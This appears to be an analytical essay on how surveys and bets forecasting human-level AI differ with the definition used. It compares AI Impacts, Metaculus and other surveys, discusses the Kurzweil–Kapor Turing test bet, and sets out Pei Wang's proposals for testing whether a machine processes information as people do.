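| AI@50, 2006 | We understand the brain's "mental steps" well enough to simulate human thought | Information processing (understanding only) | 89 | 49% within 50 years, 29% later, 21% never |
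| AI@50, 2006 | We understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | Information processing (understanding only) | 110 | 46% within 50 years, 40% later, 14% never |
| AGI-09, 2009 | AI passes a Turing test | Imitation | 21 | 2040 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | AI does Nobel-quality scientific work | Capability | 21 | 2045 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | AI can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks" | Capability | 35 | 2050 |
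| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | Capability | 170 | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Capability | 1,714 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | "all occupations are fully automatable" | Capability | 774 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Every task, as in 2023 | Capability | 1,580 in the whole survey | 2042 |
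| AI Impacts, 2024 | All occupations, as in 2023 | Capability | 1,580 in the whole survey | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Capability | Expert panel | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes four tests | Imitation and capability | About 1,800 | August 2028 |
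| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system passes four harder tests | Imitation and capability | About 1,900 | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | Capability | 103 | 22% say it exists, and the median answer is 3 to 5 years |

The emphasis on capability is partly deliberate. Müller and Bostrom chose a definition based on "behavioral ability" and avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" because they expected it to put some respondents off. Only the AI@50 poll asked for dates related to how a mind works, and those were dates for understanding the mind rather than building one.

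### What people in 2006 expected to understand

The question about "every other aspect of human intelligence" echoes the 1955 proposal that launched AI research, which conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The wording does not specify whether a simulation has to match people's behaviour or the processes behind it, and "every" sets a high bar either way. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that some people may have thought the question covered consciousness. Someone who read it that way and believed that no machine will ever feel pain would answer "never", whatever they expected machines to be able to do. Muehlhauser also thought that many of the respondents were probably students, though Müller and Bostrom report that the conference included every living participant in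 the original 1956 meeting.

The same audience was much more hopeful about understanding the brain. Nearly half expected that within 50 years we would know enough about its mental steps, or about its architecture, to simulate human thought. Some of the difference may reflect who answered. Fifty people said that machines would never simulate every aspect of intelligence, and only 19 said that we would never understand the mental steps. But 34 fewer people answered the question about mental steps, which could account for the entire drop of 31.

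Missing answers cannot account for the drop in "never" responses, from 50 on the question about simulating every aspect of intelligence to 15 on the question about architecture, because only 13 fewer people answered the second question. If everyone who answered the architecture question had also answered the other one, then at least 50 − 13 − 15 = 22 people said "never" for simulating every aspect but expected us to understand the brain's organisation well enough to simulate thought. They may have regarded thought as only one part of intelligence, or believed that we could understand how to build such a machine without ever building it.

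The date when people understand the principles of human intelligence is also an imperfect guide to when a machine will work on them. If the understanding has to come first, as Wang expects, the AI@50 answers give the earliest date for such a machine. But a developer might train a network that happened to learn as people do, and discover this only years later.

### How brain-like the first machine would be

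Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 respondents when a machine would be able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. They then asked how similar the first such machine would be to a human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 chose "extremely close to biology", which on the form meant whole brain emulation, 12 chose "substantially inspired by biology", and 12 chose "completely artificial", as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird.

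The 8 respondents who expected an emulation in effect expected a single machine to meet both the capability criterion and the structure criterion, so their dates for the two would be about the same. The 12 who expected a completely artificial machine must have thought that human capability would come before a copy of the brain, but nobody asked them by how many years. Their answers also don't show what they thought about Wang's criterion, since a machine could be built very differently from a brain and still learn on human principles.

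Sandberg and Bostrom also looked for correlations between all the answers on the form. They found three that were statistically significant, but none was between how brain-like respondents expected the machine to be and when they expected it to arrive. With so few respondents and a strict correction for the number of comparisons, only a strong correlation would have been significant.

Müller and Bostrom looked for a similar pattern in a larger group. Before asking for dates, they had respondents choose from a list of research approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI, to see, for example, whether people who considered embodied systems crucial would expect a longer wait. They found no relevant correlations between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. The four groups in the survey differed significantly on only one approach, whole brain emulation, which 46% of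 the participants from AGI conferences chose, compared with none of those from a list of the most-cited AI authors.

### Passing for human or doing Nobel-quality work

Baum and colleagues asked the same 21 people about two behavioural criteria, the Turing test (an imitation criterion) and Nobel-quality scientific work (a capability criterion). They also asked about doing as well as a third-grade pupil (about nine years old). The median years for a 50% chance of AI reaching each milestone were 2030 for the third-grade level, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality work.

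The experts disagreed significantly about the order these medians suggest, according to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the survey. One expert expected Nobel-quality work to be easier than the Turing test because a machine would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities" to pass for human. Another thought the two needed the same kinds of intelligence, but that the Turing test also required a machine to fake irrationality, imperfection and emotion. A third remark was that people get bored, let their minds wander and think about sex, all of which would probably interfere with doing science.

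There was also a case for expecting the third-grade milestone first. One expert pointed out that better language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as a third-grader. In this case, the usual objection to judging by behaviour changed a forecast date.

Medians five years apart are compatible with much larger disagreements. Suppose three experts date the two events as follows.

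| Expert | Turing test | Nobel-quality work | Years from Turing test to Nobel-quality work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2050 | 20 |
| B | 2040 | 2045 | 5 |
| C | 2060 | 2035 | −25 |
| Median | 2040 | 2045 | 5 |

The medians match the real ones, but the gap between the two events in each expert's forecast averages almost 17 years, ignoring which comes first. The medians don't show these individual gaps, which are needed to tell how much the criterion matters.

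The experts may not have had the same Turing test in mind. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that some participants asked which version Baum and colleagues meant, and were told to think of an hour-long conversation because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one through trickery. Those who did not ask could have imagined either. The language models that have passed since then did so in games of 5 and 15 minutes, which would satisfy experts who imagined the five-minute version but not those who imagined the hour-long one.

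### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The largest gap in the table is between two capability criteria that look almost the same. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. In both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore cases where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". The 2023 forecasts were still 69 years apart, and the other rounds show similar gaps.

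| Round | HLMI | Full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job. Anyone who accepts this should consider full automation at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about full automation, so individual participants didn't necessarily contradict themselves. But it assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views, and the gap between their answers must come mainly from the questions.

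Respondents who got the question about all occupations had to answer several others before it. They estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be replaced and dated that as well. Someone who has just decided that no machine will replace a mountain guide before 2090 can hardly answer 2047 for all occupations. Respondents who got the question about HLMI were not prompted in this way to think about the hardest task.

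The word "all" also becomes more demanding when people consider occupations separately. Suppose each of 100 occupations has a 99% chance of being automatable by 2060. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 are automatable by then is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A respondent who imagines one general machine that can learn anything would not multiply these chances, because such a machine would learn all the jobs at about the same time.

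Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. This probably made the HLMI dates a little earlier, but it could explain the 69-year gap only if respondents were very pessimistic about the coming century. Some respondents may also have hurried through the questionnaire and considered adoption despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, misreads the question in this way. It describes full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which the survey's wording rules out.

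Part of the gap may come from the statistics. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averages the curves. About half of the respondents gave probabilities for set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. If one of them put the chance of full automation at 20% after 50 years, they gave no date for 50%, so the shape of the fitted curve determines it. The year 2116 was 93 years ahead, well beyond the range most of these respondents considered. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

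The forecasts are much closer together at the early end. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. For a government preparing for an early arrival, the choice of criterion therefore moves the date by ten years, which is still a large gap for two descriptions of nearly the same event.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio its cause was still unclear after the 2024 round. The request to think of one of the last occupations seems the most likely main cause, because it is the only difference that directs people to the hardest case. AI Impacts could test this by asking half of the HLMI group to name and date the hardest task first.

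### Dates given in 2026

Metaculus defines AGI by lists of tests. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system that can

- pass a typed Turing test;
- answer 90% of a set of questions that depend on working out what a pronoun refers to;
- match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

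The question on the first general AI system instead requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, build a model car from instructions, answer a broad set of exam questions, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews.

Both lists mix criteria. The Turing tests require imitation, while the exams and the model car require capability. The limit on playing time is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence, because a system that needs too much experience would fail it. A machine could meet every condition without processing information the way humans do.

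In late July 2026, the median Metaculus forecasts were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the harder list. Many of the same people probably contributed to both, so the gap of just over four years is a reasonably good measure of how much later Metaculus users expect AI to meet the harder list.

Only a few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050, and its superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts' median probability that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists was 80%, so their overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. It would reach 50% later, when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. This calculation is rough because the expert who gave the median date may not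 have given the median probability.

The institute's definition excludes mainly physical work, such as building a model car, which makes it easier to meet than Metaculus's harder list. But the machine must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every remaining occupation, which makes the definition much harder to meet in that respect. The Cybernews poll set a far lower threshold, a system that can do a wide range of tasks as well as one well-trained person. Playtech reports that 22.3% of the researchers thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer is therefore around 2030, twenty years before the panel's.

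The definitions alone may not explain those twenty years, because the people making the forecasts also differed. Cybernews had only 103 respondents, and Portfolio notes that the median expert on the institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories do. The 2026 review finds a similar split between kinds of forecaster, with prediction markets and models based on computing power putting AGI in the 2030s, earlier than AI Impacts' 2047.

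### Other reasons for dates to differ

The choice of respondents can move a date by about ten years even when the definition stays the same. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median was 2040 for people from AGI conferences and 2050 for the most-cited AI authors. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents came from the AGI group and only 29 from the most-cited list. The overall median of 2040 therefore depends heavily on people who had chosen to work on general-purpose AI and might be expected to think it was coming soon.

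Opinions also change quickly. AI Impacts' date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and another five years by December 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes its surveys as very similar, apart from a few added questions and an increase in 2023 from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among researchers from the old and new venues, so most of the shift must reflect changed expectations. Even the latest date, 2042, was more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published it, and researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented because they now publish less at those venues.

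The format of the question can matter as much as either of these. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half for its probability by given years. The answers given as years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while those given as probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057.

These effects make it very hard to learn about the criterion by comparing surveys. For example, 81% of the AI@50 audience thought that simulating every aspect of intelligence would take more than 50 years or never happen, whereas AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 gave human-level capability an even chance by 2047. This difference is weak evidence that copying the mind is decades harder than matching its abilities, because 17 years of progress separate the two surveys, the respondents were different, and the people at AI@50 chose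 from brackets instead of naming years. The HLMI and full automation questions show that wording alone can produce a gap of 69 years with the criterion unchanged.

### A survey that would isolate the criterion

None of these surveys asked the same people to date both human capability and human information processing. The AI@50 poll came closest, but it asked about understanding human information processing instead of building it. Sandberg and Bostrom asked how brain-like the first capable machine would be, but not when a brain-like one would exist.

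A survey that filled this gap would need to describe two events at similar length and in a similar style. The capability event could be "machines can do every non-physical job at least as well as a typical worker in it". The information-processing event could be "a machine learns from its own experience, takes on unfamiliar tasks and divides its limited time and memory by roughly the same principles as people, whatever skills it has so far". Every respondent would get the same assumptions about wars and funding, and the same format for giving dates. The surveyors would assign people at random to five groups.

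| Group | What respondents date | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability, worded in terms of jobs | Baseline |
| 2 | Capability, worded in terms of tasks | Comparing it with group 1 shows the effect of wording alone. |
| 3 | Information processing | Comparing it with group 1 shows the effect of the criterion between different people. |
| 4 | Capability, then information processing | Each person's two dates show their own gap. |
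| 5 | Information processing, then capability | Comparing it with group 4 shows whether the order of the questions matters. |

Group 2 is essential because forecasts have given different dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined by tasks, and full automation, which is defined by jobs. If those dates are 30 years apart, a 20-year difference between the capability and information-processing criteria would not be large by comparison.

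The groups that date both events would give the most precise answer. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses in 2024, which would make five groups of 316. Müller and Bostrom's 50% dates had a standard deviation of 153 years, because a few people named years in the distant future. With that much variation, the difference between the average dates of groups 1 and 3 would have a standard error of 153 × √(2/316), or about 12 years. If the gap between each person's two dates had a standard deviation of, say, 20 years, the average gap in group 4 alone would have a standard error of 20 / √316, or about 1 year. The surveyors should report the distribution of those gaps, and count separately the people who think that one of the events will never happen.

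Surveyors should also check that respondents understood the difference between the two criteria. They could describe one system that designs bridges like a professional but learns as no human does, and another that learns like a human but has only watched a warehouse for a few months, then ask which criterion each system meets. A respondent who gives the same answer for both criteria probably hasn't understood the distinction, so their two dates would reveal little about it.

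Surveyors could help separate views about the two events from general optimism by asking a conditional question, such as "Suppose machines can do every non-physical job by 2035. How likely is it that a machine will work on human principles by then?" An answer of 90% would mean that the respondent expects the second event to come first or soon after, while 10% would mean that they expect machines to reach that capability without working on human principles. If most answers were near 90%, a capability forecast would also give a rough latest date for a machine that works on human principles, but the existing surveys would barely help to date one if most answers were near 10%.

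## How forecasts under each criterion could be checked

Even if a survey separates the two criteria clearly, somebody has to decide years later whether each has been met. A forecaster can prepare by fixing a test, naming a judge, or adopting a theory of intelligence. A fixed test suits behavioural criteria best. A judge can apply any criterion, but the information-processing criterion also needs a theory to specify which principles of information processing count.

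### A fixed test: the Kurzweil and Kapor bet

In 2002 the futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity the winner chooses. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Each trial has three judges, three human "foils" and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, so a trial includes 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may invent their life stories.

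Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or exceed that of at least two foils. In this made-up trial, judges 1 and 2 decide that the computer is human.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
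| Foil A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The computer meets the first condition but fails the trial, because it outranks only Foil C.

These rules are far more detailed than those in most forecasts of human-level AI, but they don't specify, for example, how many of the trials in a session the computer has to pass. Each session has at least three. If the computer has a 60% chance of passing each of three independent trials, it will pass at least one 94% of the time and all three only 22% of the time. A three-member committee has to settle such details. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their nominees, are two of the members and choose the third together.

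The committee also picks the judges, and that choice may matter more than any other rule. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". An ordinary user who chats with a language model without trying to catch it out may accept it as human, while an AI expert who knows its typical weaknesses may expose it. Rapaport argues that there is no single Turing test, and that it is better to ask whether a system consistently passes many such tests with many judges.

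Nobody seems to have held a session under the bet's rules by October 2026. Any committee member may call one early by paying for it. The longest games in Jones and Bergen's experiments lasted 15 minutes, an eighth of the time the bet requires. Barnett (2020) put the bet to Metaculus users in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in late October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass by 2029, according to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* (2026).

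The written rules have already prevented one false alarm. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling 33% of judges in five-minute conversations. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and ignorance. A writer for the Daily Dot asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil the money. Kurzweil stood to win but was not impressed. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he posted a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot and expected a long period of dubious claims.

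### Passing without the ability

In Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*, Kurzweil claims that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence could get a machine through a properly designed Turing test. Memory may be a counterexample. Two people typing a combined 40 words a minute produce about 4,800 words in two hours, which fits in a modern language model's context window. A model that could not form lasting memories could therefore recall everything the judge had told it, yet be unable to learn a job over several months. The interviews in the test would be too short to reveal this deficit.

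A pass would also not show how the machine worked. Kurzweil based his prediction largely on reverse engineering the brain, and expected people to understand how it works well within thirty years. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience in a body, and that much of what they learn is never written down, so a machine could not get it from books. If a language model trained on text wins the bet for Kurzweil, Kapor will have been wrong about what such a machine can say. Kurzweil will have been right about the date, but the result will not have tested his main argument.

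The bet demands more than human-level ability in one respect, because the machine has to invent a convincing human past, which Kurzweil thinks most people could not do.

### A judge: waiting for Nick Bostrom

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other risks. In one question, it asked them for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by certain dates that AGI exists. Hadshar gives the median answers in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

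| Group | People who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

This kind of question is easy to resolve, because anyone can check whether Bostrom has made the announcement. He can also weigh evidence that nobody anticipated in 2022, including evidence about how a system works. But the forecasters had to predict both AI and Bostrom. Suppose one of them gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050, thinks Bostrom would acknowledge it with 80% probability, and allows a 5% chance that he would announce it wrongly if it did not exist. The answer is

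0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.35.

Another forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance, thinks there is a 70% chance Bostrom would acknowledge it if it arrived, and is sure he would never announce it too early. That also comes to 35%, so the two forecasters give the same answer even though they disagree about AI.

Bostrom might also change his definition or refuse to give an opinion. He would be 127 in 2100, so a question that runs until then needs a rule for replacing him. Kurzweil and Kapor planned for this by letting the foundation that administers their bet appoint people to represent their views. A panel vote, which the Forecasting Research Institute adopted for a later forecast, depends less on any one person, though the panelists may all make the same mistake.

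The tournament also included a fixed test, so the two methods can be compared. Participants estimated when a single system would meet conditions like those on Metaculus's harder list, but with the video game in place of the model car. The superforecasters' median was 2060. A straight line between their probabilities for Bostrom's announcement in 2050 and 2100 reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years later. For all the experts, the dates are 2046 and about 2056. These gaps are rough, but Hadshar also concludes that the superforecasters considered the fixed test easier to meet.

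A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that would transform the world as profoundly. Under that definition, the superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2070 was much lower, at 13%. The comparison isn't exact, because more superforecasters answered the survey and they had no incentive to be accurate. Even so, they were evidently not assuming that Bostrom would wait for AI to replace all workers.

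The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If the other forecasters' median is 20%, someone who predicts 20% scores well whatever Bostrom later announces. This method encourages careful thought, but it cannot show whether the forecast was right.

### A theory: scoring Wang's forecast

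Wang gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2030. If his probability rose evenly between those years, it reached 10 + 6 × 4 = 34% by the end of 2026. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event has happened and 0 if it hasn't. A lower score is better, and anyone who answers 50% gets 0.25 either way. Wang's score for 2026 is

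(0.34 − 0)² ≈ 0.12 if the event has not happened,

(0.34 − 1)² ≈ 0.44 if it has.

Assuming an even rise makes little difference. If the event were instead equally likely in each year, given that it had not yet happened, the probability for 2026 would be about 37% and the scores would be 0.14 and 0.40. The criterion matters far more, because it can move Wang's score from clearly better than a coin toss to clearly worse.

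Hall gave the same two years, so his probability for 2026 is also 34%. If AI is by then as good as people at the subjects Kruel listed but does not work on human principles, Hall's forecast scores 0.44 and Wang's scores 0.12. If Chen and colleagues judged both forecasts by their own standard, which they think frontier models have already met, both would score 0.44. The scores for 2030 would not separate the two forecasts, because both men gave 50% for that year, which scores 0.25 whatever happens.

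### What Wang has said since

Wang does not think that language models meet his criterion. In his 2023 essay *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, he argued that imitating human language cannot produce intelligence, even with added data from sensors and movement. If A is B and B is C, then A is C, whatever the letters stand for. But ChatGPT handled some cases of this inference well and others badly, often depending on how much relevant training data it had. Wang concluded that it was imitating people's reasoning.

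Wang (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, separates two meanings of "inference rule". One is a rule of derivation, such as inferring Q from P and "if P then Q". In a reasoning system like his, this rule is built in and applies automatically to any subject. The other is an implication learned from experience, such as "lightning brings thunder". Wang thinks that a language model can learn a rule of logic only in the second way, as another fact that it may or may not apply. He therefore accepts that such models solve many reasoning problems but denies that they have a reasoning mechanism.

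Wang notes in the same talk that new models usually fix some of the failures of older ones, so his criticism of ChatGPT's mistakes may soon be out of date. His claim about mechanism could still be true however many questions a model answers correctly. Researchers could test that claim by looking inside a model for a procedure that works the same way on unrelated subjects, as Anthropic's researchers looked for the procedure Claude used to add numbers.

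Wang does not appear to have published new dates to replace 2020, 2030 and 2050. Since he excludes language models, his event can have happened by now only if some other system qualifies, and the obvious candidate is his own, NARS. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* includes a 1993 report on NARS version 2.2, so he has been developing it for more than thirty years. In 2025 he was still working on getting it to monitor and control itself and to turn its own chains of reasoning into reusable knowledge. He also listed the NarsGPT project among his efforts to use language models as tools. His home page, *Dr. Pei Wang*, still offered an open-source version of NARS in 2026 and announced a new book in Chinese on intelligence as adaptation. He presents all this as continuing research, not as the arrival of human-level AI.

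By Wang's own standard, then, 0.12 is the most plausible score. However, in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) treats humans and NARS as the same general kind of system, because both adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. If sharing those principles is enough, the event he forecast had arguably happened before Kruel asked about it, and even his 10% for 2020 would score a poor 0.81. He presumably had a much more complete system in mind, but he never specified how complete. At present only Wang could resolve his forecast with much confidence, and he has an interest in the result.

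### What a checkable processing criterion would need

Other people can resolve such a forecast only if it names principles that some real systems would fail. "Learns from experience" excludes almost nothing, whereas "keeps revising its beliefs throughout its working life, giving more weight to conclusions with more evidence" would exclude a program that retains nothing new after its training. The forecast should also specify which version of the theory it uses. Otherwise a machine that qualified in 2035 could stop qualifying in 2040 because psychologists had revised the theory.

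The principles then have to predict signatures, or patterns that a tester can observe. Wang suggests looking at how fast a system's score rises instead of how high it is. He points out that the original intelligence quotient was mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 125. The table applies his idea to three imaginary systems that spend 20 hours on the same series of tasks.

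| System | Score at the start | After 10 hours | After 20 hours | Gain in the last 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Program that learns one skill and then stops | 20 | 68 | 70 | 2 |
| System that keeps adapting | 10 | 30 | 50 | 20 |

An exam at the end would rank the fixed program first and the adaptive system last, while Wang's measure would reverse that order. Wang expects an adaptive system to improve at a roughly constant rate, but this can't hold for a single task, since people who practise one skill improve quickly at first and then level off. A tester would therefore have to keep introducing new kinds of task and compare how quickly people and the machine learn each one.

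Mistakes can also be evidence that a machine processes information as people do, but they have to be compared with the mistakes people actually make. Wang complains that ChatGPT reasons better about familiar subjects, but so do humans. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Most choose wrongly when the cards show letters and numbers, but they do much better when the rule is about who is old enough to drink beer. A machine whose logic never depended on the subject would reason better than people but less like them. A forecaster has to decide whether the principles shared by humans and machines include this weakness.

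Limited resources are essential to Wang's theory, so it is useful to test systems under time pressure. Wang proposes comparing a system's answers at different moments and with different amounts of memory. Suppose a tester asks for a delivery route after one second, ten seconds and a minute. A system that manages its time as Wang describes should have a usable route early and a better one later, while a program that has to finish its calculation first would have no route until then. Satellite navigation might also pass this test, so the test is informative only in combination with others.

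In all these comparisons, testers need to equalise the experience of people and the machine as far as possible. They could invent a small world with unfamiliar objects and rules, then give both the same observations in the same order. ARC-AGI-3 already uses unfamiliar games, though its score counts only actions. People would still draw on decades of general experience, and a language model on its training data, so testers would have to vary how closely the world resembled anything familiar and check whether the results changed.

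Wang suggests testing systems with different bodies on the same kind of learning, but with different component actions. A robot on wheels might learn to combine reversing and turning into one manoeuvre, while a person learns to combine lifting and twisting to open an unusual lock. The tester would compare how many attempts each needed and how well the new skill transferred to a similar problem.

Wang does not believe that any single test can settle how intelligent a system is, because every choice of problems introduces some bias. That position is reasonable for research, but a forecast needs a rule for deciding whether it has come true. The rule could require a machine to show at least eight of ten listed signatures and, on each, to fall within the range of the 95% of people closest to the average. Both thresholds would be arbitrary, but everyone would know them in advance.

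### Whether this is behaviour again

Learning curves, mistakes and response times are all aspects of a system's behaviour, so someone who prefers a behavioural criterion could fairly object that Wang's supporters have only proposed a longer behavioural test, and that a different mechanism might still produce all the same patterns.

Even so, such a test gives much stronger evidence about the mechanism than a task score does. Suppose a tester gives a machine a 10% chance of working on human principles, or odds of 1 to 9. A high exam score that any capable machine would probably get leaves those odds unchanged. Suppose also that each signature has an 80% chance of appearing if the machine shares the principles and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Each signature that appears then multiplies the odds by 4. Three of them, if independent, raise the odds to 64 to 9, or a probability of about 88%.

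Real signatures are unlikely to be independent, so the evidence would be weaker than this. It would be weaker still if developers had trained the machine to produce the signatures, as Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict human choices. To guard against this, the tester could deposit the list of signatures with a third party before the forecast opens and reveal it only after the developers submit their machine.

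A forecaster who still wasn't satisfied could add a condition about the machine's internals. Suppose the theory is that a system gives more weight to beliefs with more evidence. Researchers could find the part that supposedly records the amount of evidence, disable it, and check whether the machine starts abandoning well-supported beliefs after a single counterexample. This test would no longer be purely behavioural, and it would require access that a company might refuse.
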